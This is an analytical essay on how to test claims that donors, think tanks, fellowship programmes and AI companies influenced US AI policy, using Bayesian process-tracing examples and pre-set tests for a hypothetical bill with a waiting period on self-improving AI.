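In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published an article on federal records it had obtained about Jason Matheny's hiring of Ben Buchanan for the Biden White House. Matheny had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He brought Buchanan in from there under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits.

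The headline says that a nonprofit "shaped Biden-era AI policy", and the article supports this with a chain of connections. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. CSET employed Buchanan, who became one of the main designers of the restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later urged the Trump administration to keep those restrictions.

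Each of these connections seems to be real, but the donor influenced the export controls only if the grants changed what CSET thought, CSET changed what Buchanan thought, and Buchanan changed the controls. His reputation as an architect of the policy supports the last step. The reported records are about his hiring and pay, so they do not bear on the first two. If we give the first two steps a 50% chance each and the last one 80%, the chance that all three happened is 20%.

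The records also make the arrangement look more ordinary. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the donor was not paying for his work at the White House. Anthropic's letter came in 2025, when the controls already existed, so it is evidence that the company liked the policy, not that it had asked for it. The article concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them, in which case the money did not produce the opinion.

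Buchanan told the newspaper that he had complied with all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He would probably have said this whether or not CSET had influenced him, so the denial is weak evidence. His emails with former colleagues at CSET while officials were designing the controls would be far more useful, as would anything he wrote about chips before he joined the think tank.

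Critics of industry draw the same kind of inference from political spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections "to buy political influence". Although the sum is strong evidence that the donors wanted influence, it is weak evidence that they gained it. In October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the industry's best-known political fund as in "dire straits", although it had started with more than $100 million.

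### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people who know about technology and pays for them to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for Horizon's first group of fellows. Bordelon found them in the offices of Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three leading on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader, and in Blumenthal's office. His sources feared that the fellows would draw attention from present harms, such as bias, to possible human extinction.

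The article establishes contact, since the fellows worked inside the offices. Open Philanthropy had advertised that they would help with "drafting legislation", and photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. There is little evidence of anything beyond contact. Bordelon did not identify a sentence in any bill that a fellow had written or changed. Young's fellow worked on biosecurity, and a spokesperson said the fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

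Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular congressional offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 partly contradicts him on screening. It said that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that they need not hold any particular worldview. Even if a fellow was chosen for their beliefs, that would not show that they influenced policy, because they might have spent the year answering constituents' letters.

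The same offices had other outside help. Two months later, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Heinrich and Rounds also had AI fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of that programme's money, and Horizon gave $150,000. By early 2025, Rounds also had a fellow working on AI from TechCongress, a nonprofit that avoids corporate money (TechCongress, *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*). Someone who disliked one of Rounds's AI bills could therefore blame it on a foundation worried about extinction or on five technology companies, with equally good evidence for either.

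*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025), by Robert Schmad of the Washington Examiner, linked Horizon to the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement, closely aligned with Open Philanthropy, in which many people worry about catastrophic AI risk.) Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the bill, had hosted a Horizon fellow. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

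Finding a fellow in Banks's office is a hoop test for this version of the claim, and its value depends on how many other offices would pass. Schmad counted 15 Horizon placements in congressional offices, equal to about 3% of the 535 members of Congress. If the chance of finding a fellow were 3% when the claim was false, finding one would raise a 30% belief in the claim to 93%. But the offices that write AI bills are also the most likely to want an AI fellow. If 60% of those offices had one, the belief would rise only to 42%. As Horizon places more of its fellows with members who write AI bills, we learn less from finding one behind any particular bill.

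Banks also had other reasons to write the bill. Schmad notes that people worried about China's military also support chip controls, and a source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of the controls. A dated draft of the bill written by the fellow would help settle the matter, as would evidence of what Banks's office was planning before the fellow arrived.

Horizon's supporters measure its success by its fellows' careers rather than by changes to laws. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme by the time of writing had stayed in policy or public service. That is a sensible way to judge a training programme, but it is not evidence that the fellows changed policy, and both enthusiastic donors and worried critics would want to know whether they did.

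### Why better evidence is scarce

Groups and companies often ask for similar things, so a law is likely to match a group's position even if that group had no influence on it. Cases where allies disagree are therefore more informative. In 2023, critics suspected that Open Philanthropy's network was promoting licensing to protect OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did favour licensing. But that June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". A strict licensing law would therefore have been poor evidence of Anthropic's influence.

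People also move between the organisations. In September 2023 Matheny, who already had ties to CSET, the White House and RAND, joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. If officials took his advice, any of these organisations could get the credit. Fellowships have the same effect on a larger scale. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 130 fellows have been placed in Congress and that 35 of them have moved into permanent jobs there. Connections between advocates, companies and government are now so common that finding one is unsurprising.

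The most informative documents are usually confidential. Cruz noted in his letter that agencies do not have to tell the government's personnel office about staff they borrow under the 1970 law, so outsiders may not know who worked at an agency, let alone who wrote which paragraph. As with the EU's compute threshold, failing to find a document means little if it would probably have stayed hidden even if it existed.

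Most of what becomes public comes from advocates and critics, who both gain from making the influence look large. In July 2024 Cruz accused the AI companies of influencing AI policy, and in September he accused RAND. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) added foreign governments and groups before the end of the year. All three may have had some influence, but a politician who wants to discredit a policy has little reason to mention the outsiders who failed to influence it.

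The accusations continued in September 2026, when *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) used financial backing to link organisations that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic. A few days later, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for spreading fear of AI. Critics called the attacks a distraction from the public's own growing concern. If voters are worried, an official who opposes regulation would rather blame a small movement than argue with them.

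Vague claims such as "secured influence" make this problem worse, because apparent evidence for them will nearly always turn up, even if they are false.

### Whether weak items add up

Advocates and critics can both reply that they do not rely on any single piece of evidence. A group may seem very likely to have had influence if it met the officials, shares former staff with them, appears in their footnotes and received their thanks, even though each of these facts has an innocent explanation.

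In principle, weak pieces of evidence can add up. Suppose an investigator starts with a 30% belief in a claim and finds five items, each 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the items are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 7.6 and raise the belief to 77%. If all five repeat a single source, they multiply the odds by only 1.5, and the belief reaches 39%. If three share a source and the other two are separate, it reaches 59%.

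Items can also be linked when they come from different documents. Some groups are well connected and will collect meetings, citations and thanks whether or not they change anything. Suppose a well-connected group has an 80% chance of leaving each item and any other group has a 20% chance, and that two-thirds of the groups that changed a policy are well connected, compared with one-third of those that did not. One item still multiplies the odds by 1.5, but all five together multiply them by only 2, raising the belief to just 46%. A sixth or a sixtieth item would add almost nothing, because five are enough to show that the group is well connected and more items of the same kind can only confirm that.

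Selective reporting can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an investigator looks for ten independent items, each with a 60% chance of turning up if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If five turn up and five don't, a 30% belief in the claim stays at 30%, because the absences cancel the discoveries. A fundraiser or an opponent who lists only the five discoveries makes the claim look 77% likely.

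Weak pieces of evidence are therefore most convincing together when they come from different sources and the investigator also reports the searches that found nothing. A calendar entry, a change between two drafts and the recollection of an official who disliked the group would make a better case than twenty meetings. The change between drafts would provide most of the support, though, and it may be stronger than straw-in-the-wind evidence.

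### One story and its sources

The story that outside-funded fellows were steering American AI policy shows how quickly one source can look like many. Bordelon published his investigation in Politico on 13 October 2023. Fortune (2023) summarised it four days later and credited Politico. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quoted long passages under a stronger headline.

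The Daily Caller News Foundation looked up some of the grants and political donations itself, but took most of the placements from Politico. It also gave a $50 million investment led by Altman as "$50". The New American's *Big money AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington* was evidently copied without much care. It turned a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety into $5.2 billion, and listed OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as signatories of a letter on extinction risk, although Bordelon had said only that some people at such companies had signed it.

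Cruz's letter of July 2024 gave the story official standing. He wrote that critics had "raised reasonable concerns" that fellows were shaping federal policy for their funders' benefit, and his footnote cites only Bordelon's article. Two pages later he cited a New York Post report about fellows in federal agencies and wrote, without the earlier caution, that large AI companies "are influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". His office repeated the sentence in a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, and Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported the investigation as news.

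The Washington Examiner quoted the same sentence in its 2026 article on Buchanan. Readers see a senator making a serious charge, but they have to find the letter and check its footnotes to learn that the charge was based partly on a 2023 newspaper report. Schmad's 2025 article also reuses quotations from Bordelon's, including an ethics campaigner's complaint about a conflict of interest.

Excluding the New York Post report and the Buchanan article, there are eight accounts, counting Cruz's letter and press release as one. If a reader treated all eight as independent and multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each, their belief in the claim would rise from 30% to 92%. Only two contain substantial original reporting on what the fellows did. Bordelon's uses documents and interviews, and Schmad's adds Horizon's published profiles of its fellows and the question to Banks's office. Two independent sources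 would raise the belief to 49%. If the New York Post did its own reporting as well, three would raise it to 59%.

Even these figures overstate the evidence for a claim of effect. Bordelon and Schmad give good evidence that Horizon's fellows worked in the offices where members were writing AI bills, but neither found a provision that would have been different without a fellow.

### The sceptical case

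Some observers doubt that the safety groups achieved much. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, reviewed the two years after ChatGPT's release. By then, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, Biden's executive order was in danger, and the AI Act was unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI. Leicht thought it was not obvious that the campaigns had made comprehensive safety legislation by, say, 2028 much more likely. They had raised awareness, but he expected smaller AI accidents to do that anyway.

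He also described ways in which the campaigns could have backfired. Warnings that AI would help people make pathogens alarmed some decision-makers more than the evidence later justified, which damaged the credibility of the people who gave them. The fight over SB 1047 taught the bill's opponents to work together. The Politico report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a similar reaction in Congress, where a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta persuaded key lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Representative Ted Lieu said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out, but a year later he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced models.

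Leicht's argument is serious, and he was right that the executive order would not last. But he was asking whether strong legislation had become more likely overall, not whether any group had changed a particular rule. A group could have put a clause into the AI Act and also made the next law harder to pass by annoying the French government. Leicht writes that safety advocates were mainly pushing for the Act to cover general-purpose AI, and he calls that coverage valuable. If the campaigns also created an organised opposition, they had a large unintended effect.

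Events since 2024 have weakened the pessimistic part of Leicht's case without refuting it. California and New York have passed frontier AI laws, and safety groups' political funds had become a major force by October 2026. But the two laws are narrower than the comprehensive legislation he had in mind. Hashim and Irwin's article also describes an electorate that wants AI regulation, and the safety groups may be benefiting from that support more than creating it. Leicht had predicted that public concern would grow as the risks became more tangible.

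Weak evidence that a group influenced policy does not show that it had no influence. Evidence that is 1.2 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false raises the claim's probability slightly, from 30% to 34%. A sceptic who shows that a meeting cited by an advocate proves almost nothing only returns the probability to where it was before anyone mentioned the meeting. To lower it further, the sceptic needs evidence that is more likely to exist if the group had no effect, such as a government draft that already contained the provision before the group got in touch.

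## Setting the tests before the evidence comes in

The most common misuse of Van Evera's tests is to choose the label after finding the evidence. Anyone who reads a thousand pages of memos, drafts and hearing transcripts will probably find something that looks like a smoking gun. For example, an investigator finds the same odd phrase in a think tank's report and a bill, and decides that only copying could explain it. But a matching number, date or list would have impressed the investigator just as much, so the relevant probability is that of finding any striking match, not just that phrase.

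Suppose a report and a bill could match by coincidence in 20 places, each with a 2% chance of doing so if the group had no influence. The chance of at least one match is then 33%. If the group did have influence, there is also a 30% chance of a genuine trace, which brings the chance of at least one match to 53%. An investigator who was 30% confident in the claim should therefore be only 41% confident after finding a match somewhere. If the investigator had named one place beforehand and found the match there, that confidence should have risen to 87%.

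In practice, though not in principle, it matters when the investigator estimates these chances. A match seems more remarkable once it has turned up, and the 19 places without one are easy to forget. Investigators can also favour the explanation they thought of first. Clarke cites the methodologists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel, who warn against testing one explanation first and considering others only when it fails to fit the evidence.

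### Writing the tests down

The remedy is to decide what each result would mean before looking for it. Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, set out a seven-step checklist and recommend completing the first five steps before collecting any data. For an influence claim, a procedure along the same lines would be:

1. Write out the claim, including the action, the route, the feature of the policy and what the policy would have said otherwise. Write out each rival explanation in the same detail.
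2. Put the known events in order and mark the points where officials could have chosen differently. If no other choice was plausible at some point, there was nothing there for a group to influence.
3. List the traces that each explanation would leave, and where each trace should be.
4. Estimate the chance of finding each trace if the claim is true and if it is false, and give reasons.
5. Decide which result would count as failure, and what to conclude if a file is missing.
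6. Collect the evidence, looking as hard for the rivals' traces as for the claim's, and record the searches that find nothing.
7. Ask somebody with no stake in the answer to grade each item without seeing the investigator's grades.

The fifth step prevents a claim from changing unnoticed. Suppose the investigator of the Alder Institute's claim writes down that it fails if the ten-day deadline appears in any draft from before the March meeting. A February draft then turns up with the deadline in it, and Alder's director remembers a phone call to the lawyer in January. The call may well have happened, but saying that it led to the deadline is a new claim and needs a new test, such as checking the lawyer's notes from January. According to Clarke, the more an investigator modifies a hypothesis to fit contrary evidence, the more important it is to test new predictions. If the committee had lost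 its February drafts, the original claim would not have failed, but nobody could be very confident in it.

Outside graders are useful because grading is partly a matter of judgment. Punton and Welle (2015) point out in *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* that one researcher may see a straw in the wind where another sees a smoking gun. When two graders disagree, they have often made different assumptions about how a committee works, and someone who has worked on it may be able to say which assumption is right.

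Punton and Welle also doubt that investigators can write every test in advance, since they do not always know what to look for. Nobody would have predicted that Alder's memo would cite a section of law that does not exist. It helps to read the memo before the bill. The investigator can then list the memo's mistakes and odd phrases and estimate how likely each is to appear in the bill by chance before opening the bill.

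When a match turns up by accident, the investigator can compare the bill, as a control, with 50 papers on the same subject from groups that had no contact with the committee. If one of the 50 shares an equally odd phrase with the bill, 2% is a reasonable estimate of the false-alarm chance. If ten do, the match is much weaker evidence. President Biden's 2023 order shares wording about "deception" and "obfuscation" with an earlier paper on frontier AI regulation. Nobody predicted that match before comparing the texts, so it should get this kind of check.

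### Oxfam's health campaign in Ghana

Evaluators of development work have applied these tests to advocacy for more than a decade. One of the earliest cases was a campaign for free universal health care in Ghana, which Gavin Stedman-Bryce evaluated for the charity Oxfam in 2013. Punton and Welle later used the case to illustrate the tests. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) used it to demonstrate Contribution Tracing, a method that adds explicit measures of confidence.

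Punton and Welle describe a chain of five links. Civil society groups coordinate their advocacy, the public learns about the limits of the current way of paying for health care, and the public demands free care. Officials then come to support free care because they want public approval, and the government changes its policies.

One claim, about the first link, was that the campaign had made its member groups better able to plan and work together. The two rival explanations were that the groups had already been working together and that other campaigns had brought them together. The evaluation found that the campaign had presented members with the findings of a report on Ghana's complicated national health insurance scheme, and that advocacy increased significantly after the campaign published its own report. Punton and Welle class both findings as straws in the wind. The hoop test was that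 there should have been little coordinated advocacy before the campaign, and the claim passed. This also counted against the first rival but not the second, because another campaign could have started at about the same time. Punton and Welle concluded that the evidence together gave "reasonable confidence" in the claim.

Another claim was that pressure from the campaign had made the National Health Insurance Authority change how it counted the scheme's active members. The rival explanation was that the authority was revising its method anyway. The authority had at first dismissed the campaign's report, but Ghana's delegation later said at an international meeting in Geneva that it "was very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures". Punton and Welle regard this remark as a smoking gun that gives high confidence in the claim.

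The remark deserves more weight than most thanks. Diplomats often call reports helpful, but they have little reason to add that a critic's report made them revise official figures. If a delegation would say this in 20% of cases where the report had prompted the revision and 1% of cases where it had not, the remark raises the probability that the report prompted the revision from 30% to 90%. But the speaker may just have been polite, or may not have known why the authority's statisticians acted. If the 1% is really 5%, the probability rises only to 63%. A dated work plan from the authority would test the rival explanation better, because it could show whether the revision was under way before the report came out.

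Even if the claim about the figures is true, it does not show that the campaign moved Ghana towards free health care. Punton and Welle warn that a causal chain is only as strong as its weakest links. If each of the five links has an independent 80% chance of being real, the whole chain has only a 33% chance. A broken chain would not prove that the campaign had no effect, since the campaign might have worked in another way.

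The Ghana case is also a weak trial of fixing tests in advance, because the analysts graded evidence that Stedman-Bryce had already collected. Barbara Befani recalled in a 2021 report for EBA, a Swedish expert group on aid, that the Bayesian analysis began as a reworking of Oxfam's existing evaluation. Befani and Stedman-Bryce argue that explicit criteria reduce confirmation bias. They may be right, but a better trial would be an evaluation in which the evaluators wrote down the criteria before anyone went to Geneva.

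Between 2012 and 2017 the French government launched 80 evaluations of its own policies. To study whether these had changed the policies, two researchers, Thomas Delahais and Clément Lacouette-Fougère, started by designing tests. According to Clarke, they built ten from real-world indicators and applied them to eight evaluations, interviewing between 5 and 13 people about each. They used the tests to judge whether a contribution was possible, whether it was probable, and how intense it was. Judging intensity kept them from overstating contributions that were real but marginal. They had picked the eight as best cases, so the results cannot show how often such evaluations influence policy.

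### What the method costs and what it can answer

In 2015 Punton and Welle knew of no completed impact evaluation that had used the full five-step method, and they warned that several steps might be difficult in practice. A chain of five links with two rivals at each link gives an evaluator 15 explanations to investigate. Clarke adds that process tracing can be very time-consuming when evaluators lack decisive evidence and have to rely on straws in the wind. Evaluators also need research training and a deep knowledge of the case. It makes sense to start with the hoop test that takes the least effort, because a claim that fails it may need no further work.

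Process tracing suits questions about a known outcome and a suspected cause. In *Process Tracing in Impact Evaluation* (2015), a blog post about their work, Welle and Punton note that randomised trials may not give satisfactory answers about whether a campaign contributed to a policy change. Ghana has one national government, so nobody could have assigned the campaign to half of a large sample of governments. Process tracing can show how and why a cause produced an effect, but it cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention, according to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from IIED, an environment and development institute. A donor can use it to ask whether a campaign helped to get a clause into a law, but not how many lives the campaign saved per dollar.

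### A waiting period in a bill that does not exist yet

With current proposals for AI legislation, investigators can write the tests first. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI.

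Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to the passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

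Suppose a bill introduced in Congress in 2027 contains a waiting period of this kind. The claim to test is that the staff who prepared the bill took the waiting period from Amodei's proposals, either by reading them or through Anthropic's lobbyists, and that the bill would otherwise have had a different limit or none.

Several other people had already proposed ways to limit AI's role in its own development. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, suggested that companies should use only older models for AI research. Six days before Amodei's essay, Eli Lifland and a colleague discussed the same idea, calling it "deployment lags", in the post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Representative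 Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving models until safeguards existed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

| Possible source | Date | What a bill based on it would probably contain |
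|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 5 August 2026 | A minimum age for any model used in AI research, perhaps nine months |
| Khanna's planned bill | September 2026 | A ban until safeguards exist and an agency approves, with no fixed number of days |
| Amodei | 30 November 2026 | A wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, which an agency can lengthen |
| Pachocki | By 2 December 2026 | A limit on perplexity or similar measurements |

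Congressional staff could also come up with the idea of a waiting period without any of these sources. American law already makes companies wait before completing large mergers, and the unsigned May 2026 draft of President Trump's order gave the government up to 90 days of early access to new models. A 90-day figure is therefore not very distinctive by itself.

The investigator can now write down three tests. The probabilities are guesses, and the claim again starts at 30%.

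| Test | What to look for | Document that would settle it | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The waiting period first entered the bill after 30 November 2026 | The dated drafts held by the lawyers who write bills for Congress | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Smoking gun | The sponsor's staff gave those lawyers Amodei's passage as a model for the clause | The staff's written drafting instructions | 30% | 2% | 87% | 23% |
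| Straw in the wind | The sponsor praises Amodei's proposals when announcing the bill | The sponsor's press release | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |

This hoop test is easy to pass, because most clauses in a 2027 bill would date from after November 2026 whoever suggested them. It also has a loophole, since Anthropic may have shown the idea to congressional staff before Amodei published it. The investigator should decide now whether that would count, and ask Anthropic for a dated copy of any earlier proposal. Otherwise, if a draft of the clause turned up from October, Anthropic's supporters could respond that Anthropic had discussed the idea with staff in September.

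The press release is only straw-in-the-wind evidence because even a sponsor who had never used the essay would want to point out that the head of a leading AI company supports the restriction.

If the claim passes the hoop and straw tests but a proper search doesn't find the drafting instructions, confidence in the claim rises only from 30% to 35%, assuming the three results are independent. This outcome is likely even if the claim is true. Without tests written in advance, someone could easily turn the same evidence into a story in which Amodei publishes a proposal, a senator praises it and Congress takes it up.

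All three tests concern uptake. The best evidence of effect would be an earlier draft from the same office that set a different limit, such as Khanna's ban, and a note explaining why the staff replaced that limit.

Most of these documents will be hard to get because the federal Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so it makes sense to arrange access early. Anthropic could deposit dated copies of what it sends to congressional offices with a university library, which would release them after the vote. Staff could agree to be interviewed then too, before their memories fade or they take jobs with one of the companies.

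### Why an unusual request is easier to trace

Amodei's other principles would be harder to trace because others support them too. He wants evaluators embedded in every frontier AI company, but Khanna's planned bill would also put independent auditors inside each one, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has advocated similar steps. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause, but many other people want the same.

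Before the bill exists, an investigator could ask how strongly each feature would indicate that Amodei's proposals had any influence on it. Embedded evaluators might have a 95% chance of appearing if the proposals influenced the bill and a 70% chance if they did not. Finding them would raise a 30% belief in influence to 37%. A waiting period might have corresponding chances of 60% and 10%, so finding one would raise the same 30% belief to 72%. The waiting period is less likely than the evaluators to appear in the bill, but finding it would be much stronger evidence of influence.

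Influence is hardest to trace when the request was vague. "Pacing" the frontier had become a popular idea by November 2026, but Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". A group that had asked Congress to pace AI development could claim credit for almost any rule that slowed it down.

A request stops being unusual once other people adopt it. If think tanks and rival companies start asking for 60-day waits in early 2027, the chance that a bill would contain a wait without direct influence from Amodei might rise from 10% to 50%. Finding a wait in the bill would then raise the investigator's belief in the claim from 30% to only 34%. If those groups had taken the idea from Amodei, he would still have influenced the bill indirectly, but the investigator would have to test that separately. It would help to record now who has asked for a wait,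 in what words and on what date.

Lifland points out that the AI Futures Project had written about the idea before Amodei did, but does not claim that Amodei got it there. A waiting period in a bill could have come from either source, so its details would be better evidence. A minimum age of nine months for all models would point towards the AI Futures Project. A wait set in days, with an exemption for minor upgrades and the option for an agency to extend it, would point towards Amodei. If Amodei got the basic idea from the AI Futures Project and Congress got it from Amodei, both influenced the bill, but supporting the Project's claim would require evidence about what people at Anthropic had read.

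Khanna has helped later investigators by naming his sources. He told CNBC that he based his bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, and not on what AI executives wanted. The denial is weaker evidence than the list of names, because a politician proposing to restrict AI companies has a reason to distance himself from their executives. But he made the statement in September, before anyone could have known which version of the idea Congress would take up. If a 2027 bill grows out of Khanna's, his statement will count against Amodei's claim to the general idea of restricting self-improvement, though not against a claim to a waiting period added later.

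None of this makes the waiting period a better policy. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because companies would continue their research with the best model they had already deployed. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use versions of the same AI Futures Project model, so their broad agreement is weak support for either. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers even slowing down inadequate and wants companies to stop.

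Funders who reward traceable influence could also make policy worse. A group that needs to prove its worth might ask for an odd number or an unnecessary exemption just so that it can recognise the detail in a finished law. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for mandatory outside testing and embedded evaluators, which may well do more for safety than a short wait. But so many people have asked for them that probably no single group could prove it made the difference.
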